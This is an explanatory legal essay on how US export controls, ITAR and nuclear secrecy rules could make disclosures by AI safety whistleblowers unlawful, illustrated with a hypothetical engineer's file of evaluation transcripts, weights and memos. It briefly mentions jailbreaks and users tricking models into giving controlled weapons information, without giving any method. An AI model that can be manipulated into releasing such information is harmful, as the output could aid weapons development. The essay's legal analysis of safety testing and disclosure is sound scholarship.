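# Export controls and restricted-data laws that could make AI safety disclosures unlawful

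## AI safety disclosures and the laws that can forbid them

A safety disclosure means telling anyone outside the need-to-know circle about a risk, failure or breach in the development or use of an AI model. The person disclosing is typically an employee or contractor of the company that built the model. Much of the discussion of such warnings concerns how the company may retaliate, such as by dismissing the employee, suing, or taking back shares. Export control and official secrecy laws pose a separate problem because they restrict the transfer of certain technical information. Someone who gives that information to the wrong recipient can commit a crime even if the warning is true and the company does not object.

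Governments have a practical interest in hearing warnings about AI risks. LawAI, a legal research institute, has observed that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research in which whistleblowers surfaced 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But AI risks can be harder to report safely than fraud. An accountant can describe a false invoice without revealing anything dangerous, while a warning that a model can help build a pathogen may not persuade anyone who hasn't seen the model's output. More convincing evidence is also more likely to contain technical detail that the law controls.

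### Private secrets and public law

An employee considering speaking out will probably think first of their confidentiality agreement. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. One of them, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It was free to do so because Kokotajlo would have owed the promise only to OpenAI. A company can waive a confidentiality agreement or decline to sue over it. A legislature can also make the agreement unenforceable, as the AI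 whistleblower bills before Congress in August 2026 would do.

Trade-secret law can bind people who never agreed to secrecy, but as with a contract, the owner of the information can permit disclosure. The law also has an exception for whistleblowers. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, a person is not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Code also requires employers to give notice of this immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, and it does not apply to reporting a danger that is not a suspected violation of law.

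The state, not the employer, has the right to enforce export and secrecy laws. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) makes it unlawful for any "person" to violate the export rules issued under it. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision lets the Secretary of Commerce impose civil penalties and makes willful violations a crime. An employer's permission does not replace a government license. The *Penalties* provision also forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited act, so a manager who approves an unlawful transfer may break the law as well.

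A person can break these laws without having signed a nondisclosure agreement. The offence in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, which concerns nuclear secrets, applies to "whoever, lawfully or unlawfully" has the information, although the prosecution must also show an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe that the data will be used that way. Government staff with security clearances do sign nondisclosure agreements, but the wording that Congress requires in them, which the NSA Office of the Inspector General reproduces, preserves the duties and rights created by statutes and executive orders, including rights to communicate with Congress. Cancelling the agreement would not change those duties or rights.

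### Four US regimes

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on civilian and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and information with both commercial and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under ECRA. The core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that unlisted items of US origin are still subject to controls on who will use them and for what. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, a notice that a named item or transaction now needs a license, as it did in June 2026 with two Anthropic models. Information that needs a license for at least some destinations, recipients or uses is called controlled technology. Whether a disclosure needs a license under the EAR therefore depends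 on what the information is and who will receive it.

"Export" has a broader meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) defines it to include both sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the rule treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, an individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee. The Bureau's *Release* counts visual inspection and oral or written exchanges as releases, so a conversation in California can be an export.

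The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers them under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. ITAR calls the information it controls "technical data". According to *Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, this includes information required for the design, production, operation, repair or modification of defense articles. It excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of what a defense article does. Whether ITAR covers a safety disclosure depends on whether the information would help someone make or use a listed weapon. Nationality matters more under ITAR than under the EAR. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that a release to a foreign person is deemed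 an export to every country in which that person has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

Both sets of rules apply to information based on its content. Information can be covered whether a human engineer wrote it or an AI model produced it, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. A model's answer can therefore be controlled technology even if nobody at the company already knew the facts in it.

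Restricted Data is a category of secret information that Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept in the Act of 1954. The Department of Energy now administers it. The department's *Restricted Data* definition covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Such information is secret from the moment it is created, even if no official has marked it as classified. The government relied on this doctrine, known as "born secret" or "born classified", in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, points out that private individuals can also originate Restricted Data. Someone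 without a clearance could in principle write down their own idea and have no right to keep the paper.

By contrast, ordinary information becomes classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret only when an authorized official decides to classify it. Under the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (Executive Order 13526), the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Officials must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Many agencies have the authority to classify, and the Information Security Oversight Office issues directives that bind them, according to the eCFR.

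An engineer at a private company does not create ordinary classified information merely by discovering something alarming. But if a government contractor produces information that seems to need classification, it must protect the information and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Developers may also receive classified information from government testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Paul, Weiss remarked that the public may never see the benchmarks. A developer's staff could learn from such an assessment that their own model is dangerous but be barred from showing the document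 to anyone without a clearance.

### The engineer's file

To see how these regimes differ, suppose that a US citizen works in the United States as an engineer for a private AI developer and believes that its newest model is dangerous. The engineer has gathered five documents through ordinary work and wants to disclose them.

- Document A is a memo showing that the company skipped a safety test it had promised to carry out.
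- Document B gives test scores and a plain summary of a dangerous capability. A reader learns what the model can do, without learning how to do it.
- Document C is a set of transcripts in which the model gives biological or cyber-attack detail.
- Document D contains the training recipe, the architecture and some of the model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; a complete set, together with the architecture, makes up the working model.
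- Document E is a transcript in which the conversation touches on nuclear weapon design.

The documents differ in what they prove and what they reveal. Document A may be evidence that the company broke the law, because California and EU rules now set standards for model evaluation and risk management at the largest developers (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). That would help the engineer, since whistleblower statutes often protect only reports of violations. Document B could describe a grave danger that no law forbids. Document C may create a problem before anyone discloses it. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber evaluation can release controlled information to whoever runs it. Document D would let an outside expert check how the company built the model, but it would also give a competitor a good start on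 copying it. Only Document E raises the born-secret doctrine on its face.

The engineer has five possible recipients in mind. The nearest is a manager who is a foreign national and, for export purposes, a foreign person. This is fairly common. Just Security cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who count as foreign persons must be smaller, because some of these researchers are US citizens and, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents. Even so, reporting a concern up the chain of command, the most cautious step an employee can take, may mean showing technical material to someone the export rules treat as foreign.

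The next recipient is a US government agency or a member of Congress, followed by the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. At the end of November 2025, the office opened a reporting channel to employees, contractors and shareholders, among others (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports with supporting documents attached. An American who uploads Document C to it gives technical material to a foreign public authority, even if that authority is responsible.

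The last two recipients are a journalist and the public internet. They need separate treatment because a journalist can check a document and withhold parts of it, while an online post reaches allies, rivals and criminals at once. Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of urgent or grave danger, but they advise against adding this protection to American law, where it would be unprecedented.

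### Dangerous warnings and harmless ones

There is a serious argument for applying these laws to whistleblowers as to everyone else, because a good motive for disclosing dangerous information does not make it less useful to someone who would misuse it. If a model has worked out a missing step in making a pathogen, a transcript that proves this also reveals the step. In nuclear physics, a well-known example dates from 1940, when scientists in the United States withheld a paper showing that graphite would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that a chain reaction can continue. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist concludes that the German program might have gone quite differently had they seen the American figures. His conclusion is speculative, and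 no law compelled the American scientists to withhold the paper, but the example does show that a few measurements alone can be worth keeping from an enemy.

Careful researchers can sometimes warn of a danger without disclosing the hazardous information. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked models from four leading US developers for information on several categories of weapons, with help from an expert who had done ITAR classification work for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The institute published that finding but withheld the categories to avoid providing a roadmap, Just Security reports. Its researchers could judge what to withhold because their expert knew what the rules covered.

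Deciding whether information is controlled typically takes hours of expert analysis, according to Just Security, and an engineer acting alone seldom has that help. The answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location as well as on the text. The company's own export lawyers are the obvious people to ask, but asking them may reveal the plan to disclose. Experience with confidentiality agreements suggests that an engineer who is unsure of the law will stay silent. According to a March 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, some agencies have warned that overly broad agreements are unenforceable where they restrict reports of wrongdoing to the government. Sayidali and colleagues, who draw on the same report, say employees stay silent anyway because they do not know this.

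Those findings concern contracts. Applying them to export law is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one, because prison is a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit and the threat is sometimes real. An employer that can no longer rely on a confidentiality agreement could also cite export law, rightly or wrongly. Executive Order 13526 guards against one form of this abuse by forbidding officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. But the rule restrains the officials who classify, and does little to help an employee who cannot tell which pages of a file are controlled and may therefore withhold all of them.

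## When information about an AI model is controlled technology

An employee who wants to separate the controlled pages of a file from the rest has to determine, in order, whether the EAR covers the information, whether it counts as "technology", whether an ECCN lists that technology, and whether the information is the part that the ECCN controls. Information outside the EAR, or outside its definition of technology, needs no EAR license for any recipient. Technology that no ECCN lists still needs a license for some recipients.

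The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most information at a US company by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets their scope, they apply to all items in the United States and all items of US origin anywhere. The main exceptions are published information and items that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons data under ITAR. Transferring an item that is subject to the EAR does not always require a license.

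### "Technology" and "required"

Under a note in the scope rules, the EAR do not apply to information that falls outside the definition of technology, except for the rules on foreign boycotts. In the text in force in August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item. The information can take any form. Nobody needs to know which promises a company broke, or who approved a release against advice, to build or run a model, so a whistleblower who reveals those facts is not disclosing technology.

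Test results are harder to classify. "Development" covers every stage before serial production, and its listed examples include design analyses and the "assembly and testing of prototypes". A model still in training resembles a prototype, so results that its builders use to correct it could count as development technology. But a developer could build the same model without ever learning its score on a hazard test, which suggests that the score is not "necessary" for development. The definition of "technology" used to cover only "specific information", so an engineer could also argue that a finding was too general to count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) removed the word "specific", and that engineer now has to rely on "necessary" alone.

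Information that counts as technology must also match an ECCN to be controlled. Each ECCN begins with a digit for one of ten subject categories and a letter for the type of item, with E standing for technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes* limits control to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of an item on the list. The Bureau's *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) confirmed that this limit applies to every ECCN that controls technology, including those that don't contain the word "required".

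Technology is "required" only if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a hypothetical product that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C together get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", so this control doesn't cover A, B and C, even though the controlled product can't be made without them.

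The test exempts less technology when an entry sets no numerical threshold. For military aircraft, the controlled characteristic is that the aircraft is for military use, so any technology peculiar to making it suitable for that use is "required", "regardless of significance". Entries for pathogens mostly name organisms and toxins instead of setting performance levels. By the same reasoning, even a minor step could be "required" if it is peculiar to producing a listed agent, but laboratory methods that work equally well for harmless microbes would not be. Under the General Technology Note, technology required for a controlled product stays controlled even when someone applies it to a less restricted one, so a step peculiar to producing a listed pathogen would still be controlled if vaccine makers used it too.

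### Where safety findings could meet the control list

Biological findings are the most obvious candidates for control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) names ECCNs 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354 in its rules on pathogens and toxins, along with the technology entries 1E001 and 1E351. Nearly all of these controls come from the Australia Group, whose 43 members, including the United States, coordinate their export rules to hinder chemical and biological weapons. A model's detailed help with producing a listed agent might fall under these entries, but its explanation of how infections spread would not.

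The rules for cyber findings can cover an explanation of how to write an attack program but not the finished program. The Bureau defines intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its protections in order to take or alter data, or to make the machine run someone else's instructions. The law firm Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022) reproduces ECCN 4E001.c, which controls technology for developing such software. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* adds that this technology needs a license for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies, but that the controls do not cover the intrusion software itself. The entry excludes technology that people share as part of vulnerability disclosure, which mainly helps those who report a flaw to someone able to fix it.

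An earlier version of the rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2015), would have covered more. It expressly counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as technology for developing intrusion software. The department later replaced the proposal, but that reading was plausible, and a report by a red team, the people who attack a company's own model to find its weaknesses, could easily contain such research.

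The controlled items discussed so far are things a model can help make, but in one case the model itself could be controlled. ECCN 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001.a covers the technology behind it. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is probably not "specially designed" for it. The Bureau gives the example of a garage door opener, which can send an electrical signal but is not specially designed to set off explosive charges, because it lacks the properties peculiar to equipment that does. A version of the model that a company had fine-tuned for offensive security work would be much more likely to qualify. A company that says it developed its software for general purposes must have documents from the time of development to show it, and a whistleblower may hold documents that show the opposite.

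Chip controls matter mainly to developers that design their own processors. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tightened licensing for advanced computing chips (ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090) and related software and technology. A circuit layout might reveal how to make a chip, but the number of chips a company used for training does not.

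### Information that no ECCN lists

According to the eCFR, items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are designated EAR99. Transfers of EAR99 information generally need no license unless they involve an embargoed country, a person or organization on the government's restricted lists, or a forbidden use such as work on weapons of mass destruction. US persons, including the engineer, also have a duty not to support the spread of such weapons or of missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that this duty applies even when foreign-made goods contain too little American content for the EAR to cover them.

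Several of the end-use rules depend on what the sender knows, and the EAR define knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true, which officials can infer if the sender consciously disregarded or willfully avoided the facts. An engineer who gives a file to a stranger and deliberately doesn't ask who the stranger works for cannot count on ignorance as a defence.

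EAR99 status can also change quickly. BIS can place unlisted technology in a temporary class, 0E521, while it decides whether to create a permanent entry, or it can impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter. An engineer could ask BIS for a ruling in advance, but the answer would probably come too late for an urgent warning. BIS took more than five months to answer the letter that led to its 2014 opinion on the word "required", although the letter raised only one point of interpretation. A BIS classification also may not be treated as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

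### Technical data and defense services

The EAR don't cover anything that ITAR controls exclusively, so a careful reviewer checks ITAR first. ITAR's category of technical data includes instructions for building weapons. According to guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, it also includes classified information relating to defense articles, information under an invention secrecy order (which stops an inventor from disclosing a patent application) and software directly related to defense articles.

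ITAR also regulates defense services, which include helping or training a foreign person to design, make or use a defense article. If a transcript contains weapons data, an engineer who explains the technical steps to a foreign journalist may be providing a defense service in addition to exporting the data. Telling the journalist that the transcript is alarming and that the company ignored it would not be a defense service or an export.

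The Munitions List has 21 categories, and a capable model could produce material related to many of them. The likelier ones include missiles (Category IV), military electronics such as radar (Category XI) and toxicological agents (Category XIV), which includes biological agents modified to make them better weapons. A transcript that helps someone work with an ordinary listed pathogen falls under the EAR, but one that helps them turn it into a weapon may fall under ITAR.

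ITAR has no equivalent of EAR99, so it doesn't cover unclassified information unconnected to a defense article, but the information it does cover needs authorization for almost any foreign recipient. Under the EAR, whether a transfer needs a license depends much more on the country. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that needs no license when it goes to a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

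### Information that a model produces

Information about a model and information in its output need to be classified separately because they relate to different items. A training recipe is technology for making the model. If the model outputs instructions for making a radar component, those instructions are technology for the component, whether or not the model is on a control list.

The best evidence that models produce such material comes from the Law Reform Institute's ITAR tests. Just Security reports that the researchers asked straightforward questions and did not use jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A determined adversary would presumably have extracted more. However, the researchers did not build anything to test whether the answers were right. This matters legally as well as technically, because false instructions are hardly "necessary" for producing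 anything. Whether a transcript is controlled may therefore depend on whether the model was correct, and an engineer may have no safe way to check.

Just Security's article also argues that the State Department's and Commerce Department's rules do not fit AI models, because both agencies wrote them for a known sender who gives a fixed document to a known recipient. A public model writes new text on demand for users who can lie about who and where they are. The article concludes that the company offering the model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access, and that it could face civil liability even for answers a user tricked the model into giving. Yet a company cannot classify every answer as the model writes it, and refusing every question near a controlled subject would ruin the model for legitimate research. Neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on these issues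 when the article appeared.

These arguments are persuasive about chatbots, but they do little to help a whistleblower, because the old rules fit a person who reports a dangerous answer better than they fit the company whose model gave it. A saved transcript is a fixed document like any other, so an engineer who emails it abroad is like one who emails a blueprint, which the article treats as the straightforward case.

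### Documents A to D

Document A, the memo about the skipped safety test, is clearly not technology under the EAR, so the EAR do not apply. It records what the company failed to do, and nobody needs that information to develop, produce or use anything. It is also not technical data under ITAR. The engineer should still read the attachments, because if they include a protocol for the missing test that describes how to produce a hazardous agent, those pages need the same scrutiny as a transcript.

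Most of Document B is nearly as safe. The scores and the plain summary may not be technology at all, for the reasons given above. If they are, they are EAR99, because the model they relate to is on no control list. Even a statement that the model can help design a weapon should not count as technical data, because ITAR excludes general descriptions. The risk is in the explanatory detail. Stating that the model solved nine of ten production problems reveals only a capability, but an account of the hardest problem and how the model solved it may reveal the solution. Removing that account would weaken the warning somewhat but leave the main finding intact.

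The engineer, or preferably an export lawyer working with a scientist, has to classify the transcripts in Document C passage by passage. For a biological passage, the reviewer would ask whether it concerns a listed agent, whether it goes beyond common laboratory practice to something peculiar to that agent, and whether the same information is already public. The last question can be hard to answer, because a model's output may combine scattered public facts into guidance that no publication contains. For a cyber passage, much depends on whether the passage explains how to develop intrusion software or only identifies a flaw. If a passage falls under 4E001.c and no exclusion or exception applies, sending it to the EU AI Office requires a license, just as sending it to a foreign newspaper does.

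Document D's training recipe and architecture are plainly technology, because someone would need them to develop the model. The weights probably are too, since the Commerce Department put them under a technology entry, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025. But the Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule that created the entry, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded that rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removed 4E091. With no ECCN for weights, Document D appears to be EAR99 unless it contains something that another entry covers, such as the design of a custom chip or a recipe for a specialist hacking model.

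The complete weights of a model that can explain how to make a controlled item could arguably contain the controlled technology, in which case giving someone the weights would also give them the technology. The EAR definitions do not settle this, and Just Security sets aside models with downloadable weights as a separate problem. The argument is weaker for Document D, which contains only some of the weights and so cannot answer questions by itself.

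If Document D is EAR99, the engineer could probably send it to a journalist in London without an export license, unless BIS had imposed a separate requirement on that model. Sending it could still breach the engineer's contract and violate trade-secret law, and might do the company more commercial harm than disclosing anything else in the file. Sending the same journalist one page of Document C could be an export offense, even if that page were worth nothing to a competitor.

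## Exports and deemed exports to foreign persons

The EAR govern transfers of controlled technology, so an engineer who keeps it in a desk drawer has not exported anything. How the rules apply to sharing a controlled document depends on who receives it and where that person is.

The controls also apply after the page leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a reexport as sending an item from one foreign country to another, and a deemed reexport as releasing technology abroad to a foreign person from a third country. A journalist in London who forwards the page to an expert in Beijing therefore reexports it, and permission to send it to London may not cover Beijing.

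### What counts as a release

Emails and shared-screen video calls count as releases just as conversations do, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. In its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security considered a separate provision for Americans abroad who use knowledge they acquired at home, but dropped it because the existing wording already covered them. An engineer who flies to London and explains from memory how to produce a listed toxin has released the technology.

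The 2016 rule also limits what counts as a release. An inspection has to reveal the technology, so "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either. If the engineer saves Document C, the set of hazardous transcripts, in a folder that a foreign colleague could open, no release occurs until the colleague opens the document and sees the controlled part. The Bureau then regards the person who used the password, not the person who stored the file, as the cause of the release.

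The engineer can still be liable for storing a file knowing that another person will release it without a required license, or for knowingly supplying the means of access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that "access information" can be a password, a decryption key or a file's location. Telling a foreign colleague which folder to look in may therefore be enough to create liability.

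The same conversation can count as an export to different countries under the two sets of nationality rules. A researcher who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, so a conversation with her in San Francisco is an export to Canada. Under the broader ITAR rule that Boston College describes, it is an export to Iran as well. When a person's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. Companies have complained that they struggle to tell who is a permanent resident of a foreign country, and an engineer who knows a manager only from meetings would probably struggle too. In 2016, BIS agreed that the companies' complaints had merit but left the problem for later.

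The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* exempts object code (the compiled form of a program that a computer runs) from the deemed-export rule. Giving a foreign colleague in California a compiled program is not a deemed export, although giving them the source code is. The exemption doesn't apply to sending the program abroad.

### Remote use of software

BIS has issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which matter here because most people use an AI model by sending text to a company's server. In the earliest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity does not fall under the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Under the opinion, the provider is also not normally the exporter of data that a user stores or creates there, since the user gets the main benefit of exporting it.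 However, a provider that sends the user non-public software or instructions may be exporting those, and an American provider still needs a license for a service that it knows will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work.

In a January 2011 opinion on foreign network administrators who could see customers' controlled files, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider that is not an exporter cannot be making a deemed export to its own staff. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this has the concept backwards, because a deemed exporter is by definition someone who gives a foreign national access without exporting anything in the ordinary sense. The criticism seems right. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) pointed out that if neither the provider nor its administrator is responsible, the customer who uploaded the file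 is the only party left. Even under the opinion, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, foreign staff may still need a license to see controlled technology that does not belong to a customer, and at an AI developer that would include most of what a safety team handles.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers foreign users who run an application on a remote server without downloading it. It concludes that no software is exported, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but adds that "there may be export of technology in this context". For a chatbot, this caveat could matter more than the rule, because the processed data may be an explanation of how to make something. The June 2026 order against Anthropic brought into dispute whether access to a model is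 itself a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the view that it is "a considerable stretch".

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over a network. The bill was still in a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins. BIS issued a narrower rule on remote access in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a license for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data center supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Because the rule is aimed at chips, it does not affect an employee who shows someone a transcript.

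### The engineer's recipients

Suppose that one passage in Document C is controlled, and that the engineer first takes it to a manager in San Francisco who is a foreign national. If the manager has a green card, there is no deemed export. Otherwise, whether the engineer needs authorization depends on the manager's country and the passage's subject. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that certain biological technologies need no license under the EAR for Australia Group countries. A Canadian manager could probably read a passage on producing a listed toxin, while a Chinese manager would need a license. If the passage describes how to turn the toxin into a weapon, ITAR probably applies and even the Canadian needs authorization.

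The company may already have a license that covers the manager. If it doesn't, applying for one would expose the complaint, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* calls for a letter of explanation and the foreign person's resume. The engineer can avoid the licensing issue by telling the manager that the model gave usable weapons advice, without including the advice itself.

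Under the EAR, sending information to a US official is not an export if both people are in the United States and the official is not a foreign person. This holds even if an email from California to Washington passes through a server in Germany. The exclusion does not cover an official stationed abroad, although License Exception GOV, which permits some exports to governments, may apply. A foreign national who works for a congressional office or a federal agency is still a foreign person, because the definition of a release does not depend on who employs the reader. An engineer would do well to ask for a named recipient who is a US citizen before sending anything to a shared inbox.

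Uploading the passage to the EU AI Office's reporting tool is an export in the ordinary sense, even if the file is encrypted. The EAR do not treat sending or storing unclassified technology as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. So the engineer may keep an encrypted copy on a foreign server. But a regulator needs to read the report, and giving it the means to decrypt the file counts as giving it the technology.

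Whether that export needs a license again depends on the passage:

- For biological technology under the EAR, the Australia Group treatment probably makes a license unnecessary, since the office is part of the European Commission and Belgium belongs to the group.
- For technology on developing intrusion software, the likeliest help is a separate exception for authorized cybersecurity exports. It covers most recipients in allied countries, unless the sender knows or has reason to know that someone will use the material to attack systems without permission.
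- For technical data under ITAR, the engineer would need authorization from the State Department. ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues explain that they exclude controlled information about biological agents, and the EU is not among the beneficiaries anyway.

License Exception GOV covers a report to a friendly government only in limited circumstances. As Bloomfield and colleagues summarize the relevant part, a foreign agency or international organization can receive controlled technology for official use if it takes part in biodefense or counterproliferation work alongside the US government or an allied one. The EU's AI Office, which supervises companies under the AI Act, might argue that checking a model for biological risk is biodefense, but an employee's unsolicited complaint is hard to describe as part of a program with the US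 government. An engineer would be unwise to rely on that argument without a ruling from BIS.

Handing the passage to a European diplomat in Washington would still be a release to a foreign person, and ITAR's definition of an export, 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, expressly includes transferring a defense article to an embassy in the United States.

The country rules for biological technology apply to a foreign journalist as they do to the regulator. The journalist may also qualify for the cybersecurity exception, but not for the one for governments. When an engineer and a reporter meet in the United States, the reporter's own status matters more than the newspaper's. A British reporter in New York is a foreign person even if the paper is American. An American reporter for a British paper is not a foreign person, but an engineer who knows that the reporter will send the passage to editors in London may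 be responsible for the resulting export.

### Foreign experts who test models for biological risk

The deemed-export rule can obstruct safety work well before anyone considers whistleblowing. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often showed greater biological expertise than human experts. Developers test for this by asking models to design pathogen sequences, write matching laboratory protocols and engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also hold long conversations with the model about weapon design to see whether it would make an attacker more skillful. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many of the leading specialists in this small field are foreign nationals.

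Every stage of a test can involve a release. A foreign researcher may write prompts that contain controlled details, receive a protocol from an American contractor, or analyze the final report. One round of testing could therefore need several authorizations from two agencies, and later work on the model's safeguards could need more. An initial authorization can take a month or more, while companies are under commercial pressure to finish an evaluation within weeks.

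Bloomfield and colleagues say that this leaves a company with three choices. It can delay the product while competitors go ahead. It can restrict testing to US citizens and lose some of the best testers, although the law would also let it use permanent residents. Or it can proceed without a license and risk civil and criminal penalties. American testers have another worry, because the EAR forbid US persons to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good-faith testing should not count, but BIS had not confirmed this.

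The conflict is probably less severe under the EAR than the article's opening suggests. The opening names Canada, the United Kingdom and EU member states as sources of foreign expertise. These countries belong to the Australia Group, and their nationals can receive much of the relevant biological technology without a license. The article acknowledges that this may be enough for companies whose foreign staff come mainly from such countries. Experts from elsewhere and anything covered by ITAR are harder cases. Both agencies can also grant authorizations lasting several years, so a company would not have to apply again for each new model.

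There is also little public evidence of how often companies have cut a test short. The article names no such case, but it cites an October 27, 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Companies have an interest in lighter regulation, but this request concerned the tests rather than the product.

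The authors propose that BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls issue guidance on which licenses evaluators can use, commit to expedited review with fixed response times, and confirm that good-faith testing does not violate the restrictions on US persons. The agencies should also create an EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organizations. These could be limited to experts from low-risk countries, with screening, record-keeping and audits. The authors want the controls to remain, because a developer that might be liable for what its public model tells foreigners has a reason to test the model carefully.

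These remedies would let more people see hazardous results lawfully, so more people could raise an alarm inside the company. They would do little for an employee who takes the results outside it. For example, a safe harbor for approved organizations would not cover a tester who sends a transcript to a journalist or to a regulator outside the program.

### The Roth prosecution

Sharing unclassified research with foreign colleagues in the United States can lead to prison. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma devices on their wings. He went to prison for giving technical data from the project to two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, and for taking project material to China in 2006 after the university's export control officer had warned him that the work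 was restricted.

In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of violating the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in January 2011 and upheld the convictions, holding that it was enough for him to know his conduct was unlawful.

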